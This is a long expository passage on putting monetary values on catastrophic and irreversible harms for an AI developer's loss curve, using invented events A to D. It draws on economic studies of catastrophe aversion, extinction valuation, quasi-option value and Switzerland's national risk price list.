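An example with two people shows why. Suppose a factory can be built in one of two ways. In the first, Ann has a 20% chance of dying and Bob has none. In the second, each has an independent 10% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way. The unequal design can't kill both people, but the equal one has a 1% chance of killing both and an 18% chance of killing exactly one.

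If one death counts as 1 and two deaths count as 2ᵃ, the expected losses are

unequal: 0.2

equal: 0.18 + 0.01 × 2ᵃ.

The equal design has the lower loss only if 2ᵃ is less than 2, so *a* must be below 1. Anyone who prefers it on these grounds must therefore treat two deaths together as less than twice as bad as one. A catastrophe-averse person, who sets *a* above 1, must prefer to put all the risk on Ann.

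Rheinberger and Treich point out that Keeney's theorem assumes independent risks. If the factory could be built so that an accident killed either Ann or Bob but never both, each could have a 10% chance of dying. That design is fairer than putting all the risk on Ann and no more catastrophic. But a formula based only on the number of deaths gives both designs the same score, so a regulator who cares about fairness needs to look at each person's risk as well as the total.

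### What people prefer

Most of the evidence comes from surveys in which people imagine choosing safety policies for others. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 sets of results. Thirteen show catastrophe acceptance, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed.

Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought separate accidents are worse. Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although reducing the large ones would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

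A few researchers have estimated the exponent. In a study of road accidents, Rheinberger found it to be 0.84, which means that 1,000 deaths in one event count as much as about 330 deaths in separate events. The University of Oregon's *Health Risk Reductions* describes a similar pattern in choices between public medical programmes, where each additional death avoided adds less value than the one before.

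One of the exceptions tests Keeney's problem directly. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1 in 100 risk of death for each person. The second option has a 26% chance of killing two or more people. Of 118 respondents, 100 chose the certain death, which is the catastrophe-averse answer. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 chose the 1 in 100 risk for everyone. The other two exceptions are a study of 22 senior French administrators whose jobs included local safety and a study about nuclear accidents.

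The wording of the question can reverse the result. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save exactly 200 people. The other had a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving no one. When the options were described as lives saved, 72% took the certain option, but when the same options were described as deaths, 78% took the gamble.

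These surveys are weak evidence about an event like D. The choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people at risk. Exponents may be low because people find it hard to feel the difference between 10,000 deaths and 20,000, which psychologists call psychophysical numbing. If so, the low exponents may reflect a limit of imagination that most respondents wouldn't defend once it was pointed out. Some of Rheinberger's respondents gave a different reason, which was that they held planners responsible for frequent small accidents but regarded rare large ones as bad luck. An AI developer could hardly use that reasoning to discount a disaster caused by its own product.

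The cause of death may matter more than the number of people who die together. The economist W. Kip Viscusi asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of policies, in two series that both used traffic deaths as the point of comparison. According to Vanderbilt Law School, where he teaches, respondents valued preventing a death from terrorism about as highly as preventing a traffic death, and almost twice as highly as preventing a death from a natural disaster.

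Natural disasters ranked well below traffic accidents, most of which kill one or two people at a time. The order should have been the reverse if people cared mainly about deaths that happen together. This isn't a clean test of the exponent, because most respondents run a greater personal risk on the roads, and some thought that people who live in disaster-prone places had chosen to take the risk. Viscusi attributes part of the concern about terrorism to dread and a lack of control over the risk.

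In *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010) suggest that such factors could double the VSL for terrorism, from an average of about $6.5 million. An analyst who thinks deaths caused by AI deserve a similar premium can raise *v* for those deaths and leave the exponent at 1, so that the premium per death is the same whether one person dies or a thousand do.

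### The Dutch criterion

Some regulators have adopted catastrophe aversion anyway. They draw a limit line on an F-N diagram and treat a project as intolerable if its curve crosses the line. Regulators can base the line on existing structures, as the Tokyo Bay engineers did. TU Delft describes this step, which assumes that society accepts the risks it already lives with. The line's slope determines how strict the limit is for large accidents. If the tolerated frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, the slope is −1 on logarithmic scales. Rheinberger and Treich interpret anything steeper as catastrophe aversion.

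Under the Dutch criterion for societal risk, the tolerated frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths. If a regulator tolerates accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years, it must tolerate accidents with 100 or more deaths only once in 10 million years, and with 1,000 or more only once in a billion. Event B in the invented example, with 40 deaths and a 2% chance per year, would be more than 30,000 times as frequent as this limit allows.

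The main argument for a steep line is that a very large disaster does damage beyond the deaths. It can overwhelm hospitals, bankrupt insurers and stop courts from working, which leaves survivors worse off too. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues that losing 200 million Americans would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200. There is also a political argument that a regulator may lose public support if it ignores how people view large accidents. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission observed that the public seemed to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from rare severe ones.

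The strict limit can lead to more deaths overall. With an exponent of 2, removing a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people is worth twice as much as preventing 50 separate deaths a year. A regulator that could afford only one would choose the first and save an average of 0.1 lives a year instead of 50. It would then have to explain to the families of people who died separately why those deaths were given less weight.

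A limit line also compares projects badly, even for someone who accepts squaring the deaths. It applies to each point on the curve separately, so the decision depends on the worst point, not the total. Suppose plant P can only have accidents that kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people, and its curve lies 10% below the limit at each of those sizes. Plant Q can only have an accident that kills 100 people, and its chance is 10% above the limit. P passes and Q fails, although Q has about a ninth of P's expected deaths and less than half of P's expected loss when the deaths in each accident are squared. Rheinberger and Treich object more generally that such criteria lack a good theoretical basis.

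For a monetary loss curve, it is best to keep the exponent at 1 and enter the further damage separately. If event D would destroy hospitals and governments, the modeller can estimate those losses and add them to *M*, where other people can check them. Raising the exponent as well would count the same damage twice. A developer that still wants to give extra weight to large disasters should state the exponent and show the curve with and without it, because neither the VSL nor the surveys determine which exponent to use.

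## How large is the loss if humanity dies out?

The world has about 8.2 billion people. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death, the loss from all their deaths would be about $116 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion), roughly a thousand times what the world produces in a year. At the OECD's world value of $2.7 million per death, the loss would be $22 quadrillion.

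As with event D, this figure only makes sense as the price of a small risk, scaled up, because nobody would be left to pay or receive such a sum. Here that price is the $116 billion that people would together pay to remove a one in a million chance of extinction. This amount covers only their own deaths and leaves out whatever they would pay for humanity to continue after them.

### Two lawyers and a particle collider

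In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner asked whether a particle collider on Long Island was worth running, given a tiny chance that it would create a form of matter that destroyed the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) examines and disputes Posner's calculation.

Posner valued a life at $50,000, multiplied by 6 billion people, and doubled the result as a rough allowance for future lives. That gave $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting. He put the chance of a collider disaster at 1 in 10 million a year for ten years, so the expected loss was $500 million. He guessed that the research was worth $2.1 billion. Subtracting the expected loss and the $1.7 billion cost of building and running the collider left a net loss of $100 million.

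Wage studies at the time suggested about $5 million per life, a hundred times Posner's figure. Posner reasoned that because people demand disproportionately large payments to accept large risks, they probably demand disproportionately small ones, perhaps nothing, to accept tiny risks. Standard theory supports only the part about large risks, since it applies the same VSL to all small ones. Johnson objects that an unlikely accident leaves its victim just as dead as a likely one. He thinks that if people neglect small risks, they are being irrational, and that an analyst shouldn't copy the mistake.

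Using $5 million per life instead, Johnson gets a loss of $30 quadrillion for the people then alive. The collider's expected loss rises to $30 billion, about 75 times the net benefit calculated from Posner's other figures. Johnson then adds future years of life, valuing each at $129,000, a figure from a study of kidney dialysis. He assumes that 6 billion people will be alive at any time until the expanding Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable in 5 billion years. This raises the loss to $3.87 septillion, or $3.87 × 10²⁴.

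He also considers setting the loss at infinity or at zero. If the loss is infinite, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster has an infinite expected cost, and no experiment with any such chance could go ahead. The argument for zero is that a sudden end would leave nobody to grieve, and that American common law awards no damages for death itself. That argument is confused, because the price of a risk, unlike compensation, doesn't depend on there being survivors.

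Johnson concludes that cost-benefit analysis can't help a court decide such a case, because small changes in the inputs reverse the answer. As an example, he lowers the value of a life to $35,000 and raises the research benefits from $250 million to $350 million a year, which gives the collider a net benefit of $1.1 billion. The example is weaker than it looks, because three quarters of the change comes from the research benefits, which don't affect the value placed on extinction. Johnson also seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future lives. The gap between the $600 trillion and $3.87 septillion valuations of extinction, a factor of more than 6 billion, supports his conclusion better.

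### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Posner and Johnson multiplied a loss by a known probability. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman considers the case where nobody knows how quickly the probability falls as the damage grows. He argues that this uncertainty fattens the tail of the distribution, making extreme damage more probable, and that more data doesn't eliminate this effect.

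If future warming follows a bell curve of unknown width, a forecaster has to average over all the widths that fit the evidence. The wide curves account for most of the extreme outcomes, so the average has a fatter tail than a single bell curve. More observations narrow the range of widths, but most come from ordinary years and provide little information about extremes.

The second ingredient is the value of money to people who have almost none. In many economic models, the usefulness of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. In one common version, a person who consumes a tenth as much values an extra dollar 100 times as much. If each further tenfold fall in consumption is still a tenth as likely as the last, each step adds ten times as much to the expected value of a dollar as the step before, and the total grows without limit. A society that believed this model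 would give up almost anything today to have a little more in the worst futures. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

The area under a loss exceedance curve is the expected loss, and it can keep growing as the axis extends to larger losses. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of losing more than $1 billion, and the chance falls tenfold each time the loss rises tenfold. Every tenfold extension of the axis then adds another $2.3 million to the expected loss. If the chance instead falls only about threefold each time, each extension adds about three times as much as the one before, and the expected loss depends almost entirely on where the axis stops.

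The loss has to stop growing somewhere, because humanity can only die out once. Putting a finite value on civilization makes the expected loss finite, but the result is very sensitive to that value, which Weitzman compares to the value of a statistical life (VSL). He concludes that fat tails can easily matter more to climate policy than the discount rate, which economists had spent years arguing about.

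The economist William Nordhaus criticised the theorem, and by March 2009 Weitzman had drafted a response, *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. In a later symposium to which Nordhaus also contributed, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to its particulars. This was a sensible retreat, since the infinity depends on a doubtful model of preferences, in which the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as a person approaches destitution. The model implies that people would give up nearly everything they had to avoid a minute chance of destitution, which they don't do.

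*Keys to Economics of Global Warming* objects that Weitzman treats all climate scenarios as equally likely and assumes that governments will do nothing to control greenhouse gases. The objection about governments has some force for a slow disaster, since people can change course when they see it coming, but much less for a sudden one.

### What people alive today would pay

A more modest approach sets aside the value of civilization and considers only how much living people would pay to make extinction less likely. The Stanford economist Charles Jones does this for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At a VSL of $10 million, an American would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than the country's yearly output per person. The amount is large because people stand to lose decades of life. Jones points out that the United States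 gave up nearly 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

Willingness to pay isn't enough to set a budget, because the money might not buy much safety. In Jones's model, the best share of output to spend, *s*, satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*,

where *δ* is the risk of extinction, *η* is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With a 1% risk, a low *η* of 0.01 and a *V* of 180, society should spend about 1.8% of its output.

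Jones's full model gives a higher figure. It assumes a single 1% risk about ten years from now. Money could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

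The zeros come from cases where the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. With Jones's other baseline inputs, a risk of 0.1% justifies no spending because the first dollar buys too little safety, not because extinction costs nothing. Nobody has measured how much safety a dollar buys, and the budget depends on it at least as much as on the value of a life.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what share of consumption a benevolent planner would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the risk that an AI takeover kills everyone. They consider a 1% chance that this happens immediately, followed by a 1% chance that it happens 50 years later. The planner would give up between 12% and 98% of consumption, depending on how fast the economy grows and how much the planner discounts the future.

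For an immediate risk *p*, their model reduces to

share given up = 1 − exp[−*p*(ln *C* + *g*/*ρ*)],

where *g* is the growth rate after the takeover, *ρ* is the discount rate and *C* is today's consumption as a multiple of the level below which people die. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that *C* is about 47,000. For someone who consumes $47,000 a year, that puts the survival level at one dollar a year, which is far too low. If *C* were 100, the lowest answer would fall from 12% to about 6%, and the answer with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate would fall from 25% to 19%. The sums would still be enormous, but "at least 10%" would no longer hold.

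These percentages also assume logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption is equally valuable. Under it, a planner who expects 30% growth and discounts at 3% would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction for that growth. With slightly more risk aversion, the limit drops to 0.28%, because utility then has a ceiling and no amount of wealth can make up for a large risk of death. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) reports a similar drop, from 33% to 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, even a very risk-averse person in his model would accept a 25% risk. Someone who counts only people now alive treats extinction as all of them dying at once, when each would otherwise have died later of something else.

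*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, applies the US government's own methods to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and propose a set of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume the precautions would cut the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points, which would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, and that share alone exceeds the cost.

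Shulman and Thornley chose a low VSL and a high discount rate to make the test hard to pass. The weak point is their assumption that the precautions would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They call this a low bar and prefer 0.5, but they don't derive either number from evidence about the precautions. With their cautious inputs, the plan breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so even a modest overestimate could make it fail the test. With the department's main VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, it breaks even at about 0.025 points.

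### Counting future people

Posner's doubling in effect adds one future generation the size of the present one. Jones also adds one, but values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40. This triples the estimated loss and raises the best level of spending from 15.8% of output to 29.5%.

If the loss includes every later generation, its size depends mainly on the discount rate. Johnson's inputs imply that a year of life for all of humanity is worth $774 trillion. If that amount stays constant, the present value of all future years is $774 trillion divided by the discount rate.

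| Discount rate | Value of all future years of life |
|---|---|
| None, for 5 billion years | $3.87 septillion |
| 0.1% | $774 quadrillion |
| 1% | $77 quadrillion |
| 3% | $26 quadrillion |
| 7% | $11 quadrillion |

At a 3% discount rate, almost all the value of humanity's next 5 billion years lies in the first two centuries. If the yearly value grows, because there are more people or each year of life is worth more, the analyst has to subtract the growth rate from the discount rate. A 3% discount rate with 2% growth gives the same answer as a 1% rate without growth.

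American agencies discount at rates between 2% and 7%, partly because money spent now could have earned a return and partly because people are impatient. These are reasonable grounds for comparing a road built this year with one built in ten years, but poor grounds for deciding how much people in the distant future matter. At a 3% rate, one death today outweighs 2 million deaths 500 years from now.

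Rejecting impatience isn't enough to return the loss to septillions of dollars, because Johnson's figure also assumes that humanity, having survived the collider, faces no other danger for 5 billion years. Growiec and Prettner point out that a constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If that risk were 0.1% a year, the future would be worth $774 quadrillion even to someone who cared equally about every generation.

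Giving the future more weight does not always favour caution. In Growiec and Prettner's logarithmic model with 30% growth, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 34% to 88%, because a patient planner cares more about the future wealth gained if the gamble succeeds.

Many people doubt that anything is lost if future generations never exist, since nobody would be there to be deprived. Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't base policy on the view that the loss would be overwhelming. That view would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would vote out any government that demanded such sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley would let the public decide how much to spend on projects that mainly benefit the distant future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild.

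### Three ways to plot extinction

Suppose the invented developer's systems also had a 1 in 10 million chance each year of causing extinction. At $14.2 million per death, the modeller could plot extinction as a finite loss of $116 quadrillion, which fits on a logarithmic axis about two tenfold steps to the right of event D. Extinction would then add $11.6 billion a year to the expected loss, slightly less than the $14.3 billion from D. But if the modeller used Johnson's $3.87 septillion, it would add $387 quadrillion a year, more than 3,000 times the world's output, and events A to D would no longer visibly affect the total.

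A cap prevents this. If the modeller caps each year's loss at $1 quadrillion, extinction adds only $100 million a year. But D, at $1.43 quadrillion, also hits the cap, so a safeguard that turned an extinction into a disaster like D would save 8.1 billion lives and leave the curve unchanged. A cap makes sense for an insurer whose policies limit what it must pay, but it is a bad way to describe harm to the people who die.

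The modeller can also leave extinction off the money axis, draw the curve only for years in which humanity survives, and state the 1 in 10 million chance of extinction beside it. A reader can then question the probability without first accepting a dollar value for extinction. This is the clearest way to draw the graph, but it doesn't show how much to spend on preventing extinction. If a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of extinction, it is worth buying only if extinction counts as a loss of more than $20 quadrillion. Applying the OECD's world value to everyone alive gives a loss of $22 quadrillion, just above that threshold. With Posner's figure of $600 trillion, the safeguard would be worth only $30 million a year.

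## How can irreversible harm and harm to society be given a number?

Extinction is the most extreme irreversible harm. An AI developer's systems might also cause smaller irreversible harms, such as spreading instructions for making a weapon, and might damage things that nobody buys or sells, such as trust in the courts.

Every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs one way. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and can never get the afternoon back. A permanent loss also needn't be serious, as with the removal of a wisdom tooth. Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm mean either that an act closes off choices people would want later, when they know more, or that it destroys something nothing else can replace. Economists can often calculate the value of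 the lost choices, but only the destruction of something irreplaceable belongs on a loss curve, and its price is much harder to find.

(Death is permanent too, but that is no reason to raise *v*. People already know that death is permanent when they decide how much to pay to avoid it.)

### Acts that close off later choices

The main idea comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In their example, which Sunstein retells, a government must either keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to loggers, and it doesn't yet know how much each use is worth. If it keeps the forest, it can still sell the timber later, but it can't undo a decision to fell the trees. Arrow and Fisher argue that the government should count the lost option as a cost of logging. The OECD, which also credits a 1974 paper by Claude Henry, calls this cost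 the quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

Suppose the developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. Once other people have copied the weights, the developer can't recall them. Publishing now would bring $100 million in benefits, and publishing in a year would bring $90 million. The weights have a 20% chance of enabling $400 million in harm, and a year of study would show whether they would.

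| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 100 − 20% × 400 | $20 million |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then publish | 90 − 20% × 400 | $10 million |
| Wait a year, learn, and publish only if safe | 80% × 90 | $72 million |

A developer that ignores learning compares the first two rows and publishes now. But waiting is worth $62 million more with learning than without it, a difference called the quasi-option value. If the developer subtracts this $62 million from the value of publishing now, as Arrow and Fisher recommend, that value falls from $20 million to −$42 million and waiting is the better choice.

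Investors also use the term "option value" for a related measure. In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) explains that the quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who waits, while the investors' version is the net value of waiting once learning is possible. Here the investors' version is 72 − 20, or $52 million, which is also the most the developer should pay for the study, because without it the developer would publish now and expect $20 million.

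The example assumes a perfect study. If the study had a 50% chance of detecting dangerous weights, waiting would be worth $41 million. Waiting is better than publishing now if the study has more than about a 16% chance of detecting the danger.

The premium on waiting also depends on the harm being permanent. If the developer could undo the harm at any time for $50 million, publishing now would be worth $90 million and the developer would have no reason to wait. However, people don't always reverse a decision when they can. Sunstein discusses a 1989 ruling in which Judge Stephen Breyer pointed to a psychological instinct not to tear down finished projects. A company with millions of paying users may be just as reluctant to withdraw a product.

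Delay can be irreversible as well. In Sunstein's example of climate policy, carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, but a country also can't recover the money it spends on cutting emissions. Uncertainty can therefore favor spending sooner or spending later, depending on which loss is likely to be larger. The developer loses only $10 million of benefits by waiting. If the benefits of publishing in a year were below $25 million, perhaps because a competitor would have published something similar by then, publishing now would be better.

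### Why this cost has no place on the curve

It may seem natural to add the $62 million to the loss curve as the price of irreversibility, but this would count the same harm twice. Let *p* be the chance of harm, *H* its size and *b* the benefit of publishing after a year. As long as publishing without learning is still worthwhile, the quasi-option value is

*p*(*H* − *b*) = 0.2 × (400 − 90) = 62.

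This is the $80 million of expected harm that the study prevents, minus the $18 million of benefits that the developer gives up by not publishing dangerous weights. The loss curve already includes the harm as a 20% chance of losing $400 million.

The quasi-option value, which is the value of learning to a developer that waits, also differs from damage because it stops rising once the harm, *H*, passes $450 million. Above that point, a developer that had waited a year and learned nothing would do better not to publish, so the value is $72 million whether the harm is $1 billion or $1 trillion.

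A loss curve shows what happens in each simulated year. A single curve doesn't show the quasi-option value of waiting, which the developer gives up on the day it publishes, even if nothing ever goes wrong. To show it, the modeller can draw one curve for publishing now and another for waiting. The first includes a 20% chance of a $400 million loss, which the second avoids if the study is perfect. The developer can then compare that difference with the benefits it would lose by waiting.

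The lasting damage itself does belong on the curve. A curve of yearly losses can easily leave most of it out, because a permanent harm keeps costing people money after the year ends. If an event causes $10 million of damage a year forever, the modeller should enter the present value of all that damage, about $333 million at a 3% discount rate, in the year the event happens.

### Things that nothing can replace

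A destroyed lorry can be priced at the cost of a new one, but an extinct species can't, because nobody can replace it at any price. Cases in between are harder. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if repair is possible but not good enough, and adds that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a repair is good enough. For example, engineers could replace a wild river with an artificial channel that carries the same water, but people who valued the river for its origins and history would still have lost what they valued.

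Replacement cost can mislead even if the copy is perfect, because it measures what the thing costs to supply, not how much people lose without it. If a town would pay $5 million to keep an old bridge and an exact copy costs $50 million, entering $50 million overstates the loss tenfold. Replacement cost understates the loss when something is cheap to copy but badly missed until the copy arrives.

Economists can instead use surveys that ask people how much they would pay to preserve something. These surveys can capture existence value, the value people place on a species or wilderness they never expect to see. In 1989, a US federal court ruled that agencies must consider existence value when they assess damage to natural resources. If 100 million households would each pay $20 to save a species, its loss would be valued at $2 billion.

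But someone has to decide whose answers to include. A survey of one country leaves out people in other countries who care about the species, and no survey can include people who aren't born yet, although they lose the species too.

The answers also can't be added up across many losses. A household that would pay $20 to save one species probably wouldn't pay $20,000 to save a thousand, because its income limits what it can pay, as with large risks of death. Multiplying the price for one loss by the number of losses, or adding up answers from separate surveys about each species, therefore gives a total that nobody would pay. That total could still be less than people would demand in return for accepting the loss of the species.

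Sunstein rejects some critics' conclusion that irreplaceable things have no price, because people do decide how much to spend on protecting an endangered species, and the amount isn't infinite. Their spending shows what they would give up for the species, but not that the money would make up for its loss. *Incommensurability and Property Rights in the Natural Environment* (Christmas, 2017) argues that this difficulty threatens only shadow prices, which analysts assign where there is no market, and not real market prices. That may help with a woodland, which someone can own and sell, but an analyst pricing public trust has to use a shadow price because nobody can own it.

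### The Swiss price list

The Swiss government compares floods, epidemics, power shortages and terrorist attacks by converting their damage into francs, according to the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026). The office consulted 265 experts in workshops of six to 25 people. For most kinds of damage, the experts wrote down their own estimates before seeing anyone else's, then discussed them and tried to agree on one figure.

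The experts estimate 12 kinds of damage, which the office chose partly based on what the Swiss constitution protects. The office then multiplies each estimate by a marginal cost, which is roughly what society would spend to avoid one more unit of that damage.

| Damage | Rate in Swiss francs (CHF) |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 7.4 million per person |
| Injuries and illnesses | 500,000 per life-threatening case |
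| People needing assistance | 250 per person per day |
| Damage to ecosystems | 330,000 per square kilometre per year |
| Lost assets and cost of the response | 1 per franc |
| Lost economic output | 1 per franc |
| Interrupted supplies | 500 per person per day for essential goods |
| Disrupted public order and security | 500 per person per day |
| Violation of Swiss territory | by severity class |
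| Damage to cultural heritage | by severity class |
| Damage to Switzerland's reputation | by severity class |
| Lost public confidence in government | by severity class |

The evidence behind these rates varies greatly. The value of a death comes from a study of what people would pay for safety, which the government has since updated. The office assigns CHF 5 million to a death, then adds CHF 2.4 million for lost work and spending. It values a life-threatening injury at a tenth of the CHF 5 million, and a serious injury at a tenth of a life-threatening one. The rates for ecosystems and public order come from the office's own guidelines on protecting infrastructure.

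A day without drinking water counts as CHF 500 per person, and a day without air transport as CHF 5. The office developed and adjusted the weights behind this difference as it used the method, and it acknowledges that they have no scientific basis.

The rate for ecosystems handles permanent damage badly. It applies to each square kilometre for each year of damage, so 100 square kilometres damaged for 30 years count as CHF 990 million, but damage that lasts forever has no finite total unless someone picks an end date. The office sets the period separately for each scenario. It counts a burnt forest as damaged only until the early stages of regrowth are established, so the counted loss from burning an ancient forest would stop growing long before the forest returned to its former state.

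The last four kinds of damage have no rate to multiply, so the experts choose the description that best fits the scenario, and the office assigns it the middle value of the matching class of property damage. Each class is valued at about three times the one below it. The descriptions of lost confidence in government range from a few days of bad press, at CHF 27 million, to a lasting or irreversible collapse in which citizens form vigilante groups, at CHF 87 billion.

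The office set the franc values for lost confidence in government by judging each of eight levels of loss to be as bad as the corresponding level of property damage. Nobody measured what the Swiss would pay to keep that confidence. This is still better than leaving confidence out, which would value it at zero, and the published descriptions let anyone see and dispute the choice. But the prices look as precise as the price of a death, which rests on much better evidence.

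The choice of class can add more to the total than all the other harm combined. Suppose event B happened in Switzerland, cost CHF 500 million and killed 40 people, whose deaths would count as CHF 296 million. If it also led to several weeks of damaged confidence with isolated mass demonstrations, the office's method would add CHF 2.7 billion, for a total of about CHF 3.5 billion. If the demonstrations spread across the country and strikes dragged on in many sectors, the method would add CHF 8.7 billion, for a total of about CHF 9.5 billion. The office lets experts move a rating by one class in its final review, which here could nearly triple the total.

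The fixed top class also produces odd comparisons. The lasting occupation of a significant part of Switzerland counts as CHF 87 billion, less than the CHF 94.5 billion for three weeks of severe restrictions on the daily lives of all 9 million residents, at CHF 500 per person per day. Few people would think the restrictions worse than the loss of territory itself, although an occupation's total would be higher because it would score on other indicators too.

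The Swiss figures could help with event D, where the modeller needs to add the collapse of governments to the financial losses. For Switzerland, the top value for lost confidence is about CHF 9,700 per resident. Multiplying that by the world's 8.2 billion people gives a rough guess of CHF 79 trillion, about a tenth of the value of D's 100 million deaths at the Swiss rate. This assumes that people everywhere value their governments as much as the Swiss office assumes Swiss citizens do, and can afford to pay as much.

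The Swiss method produces points on a graph of damage against frequency, not a loss exceedance curve. For each hazard, the office evaluates one scenario that is serious but not the worst imaginable, because it thinks extreme events would dominate its priorities without helping emergency planners. An AI developer can't leave those events out, since most of its expected loss may come from them. For attacks and other malicious acts, the office scores plausibility from 1 to 5 instead of estimating frequency, because attackers change their plans and there are too few past cases. These scenarios therefore have damage estimates in francs but lack the probabilities needed to put them on a loss curve.

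### Violated rights and loss of control

The 12 Swiss indicators come from a method for civil protection, and none covers discrimination or loss of privacy, which are among the harms people most often expect from AI. Ziosi and colleagues report that discrimination and violations of human rights are hard to estimate even in rough categories. They say that loss of control, where people can no longer steer or stop an AI system, poses a different problem because there are no historical data on it. They also warn that numbers can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare very different risks.

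To place loss of control on a loss curve, researchers need to know its probability as well as its cost in dollars. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop with 22 experts and find few methods for assigning probabilities to AI catastrophes. Researchers disagree about how such catastrophes would unfold as well as about the numbers. The paper concentrates on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and excludes algorithmic bias and lost jobs. If developers build their curves only from the risks it covers, they will in effect count the losses from discrimination as zero.

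With discrimination, the missing number is more often the price of the harm. Suppose that in event A, an AI system wrongly refuses welfare payments to 10,000 people because of their ethnic origin. The event's $200 million loss figure covers the missed payments, the hardship they caused and the cost of putting things right, but it includes nothing for the injustice of being refused because of ethnic origin.

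Surveys of willingness to pay are a poor way to price that injustice. As with deaths, the answers would depend on income, so a violation of poor people's rights would count for less. Many people would also reasonably object to paying for a right they already have. Court awards aren't a good substitute, because they measure the company's liability. The modeller could copy the Swiss approach and decide how much property damage would be equally bad. The modeller should label this as an ethical judgement and show it separately, so that readers can replace it with their own.

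Putting even a small figure on the injustice to each person refused a payment could change the developer's ranking. At the US Department of Transportation's value per death, event B is a worse risk than event A by only $1.36 million a year, so A becomes the worse risk if that injustice is valued at more than about $1,360 per person.

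## What does the conversion do to the curve?

So far the developer's curve has shown only financial losses. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death, the four invented events look like this:

| Event | Chance per year | Money lost | Value of the deaths | Total loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $200 million | 0 | $200 million | $20 million |
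| B | 2% | $500 million | $568 million | $1.07 billion | $21 million |
| C | 0.1% | $20 billion | $71 billion | $91 billion | $91 million |
| D | 1 in 100,000 | $10 trillion | $1.42 quadrillion | $1.43 quadrillion | $14.3 billion |
| All four | | | | | $14.4 billion |

The conversion raises the expected loss from $150 million a year to $14.4 billion, and D's share of it from two thirds to 99%.

The conversion stretches the tail much more than the rest of the curve. B's loss roughly doubles, C's rises 4.6 times and D's rises 143 times, because D kills far more people for each dollar of damage. The chance of any loss stays at 11.9%, since every event that kills people also costs money. The flat section at 2.1% now extends to $1.07 billion instead of $500 million, and the one at 0.1% extends to $91 billion instead of $20 billion.

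Simulation also becomes less reliable. Most 10,000-year runs contain no D, and these runs now give an expected loss of around $130 million, which is more than 100 times too low. When only monetary losses were counted, their estimate was about three times too low.

### How much depends on the price

The expected loss is nearly proportional to *v*, but the chance of losing $1 billion or more rises in jumps. At low values of *v*, that chance is about 0.1%. Once a death counts for $7.5 million, losses in a year with both A and B reach $1 billion, raising the chance to 0.3%. At $12.5 million, B alone reaches $1 billion, and the chance rises to 2.1%.

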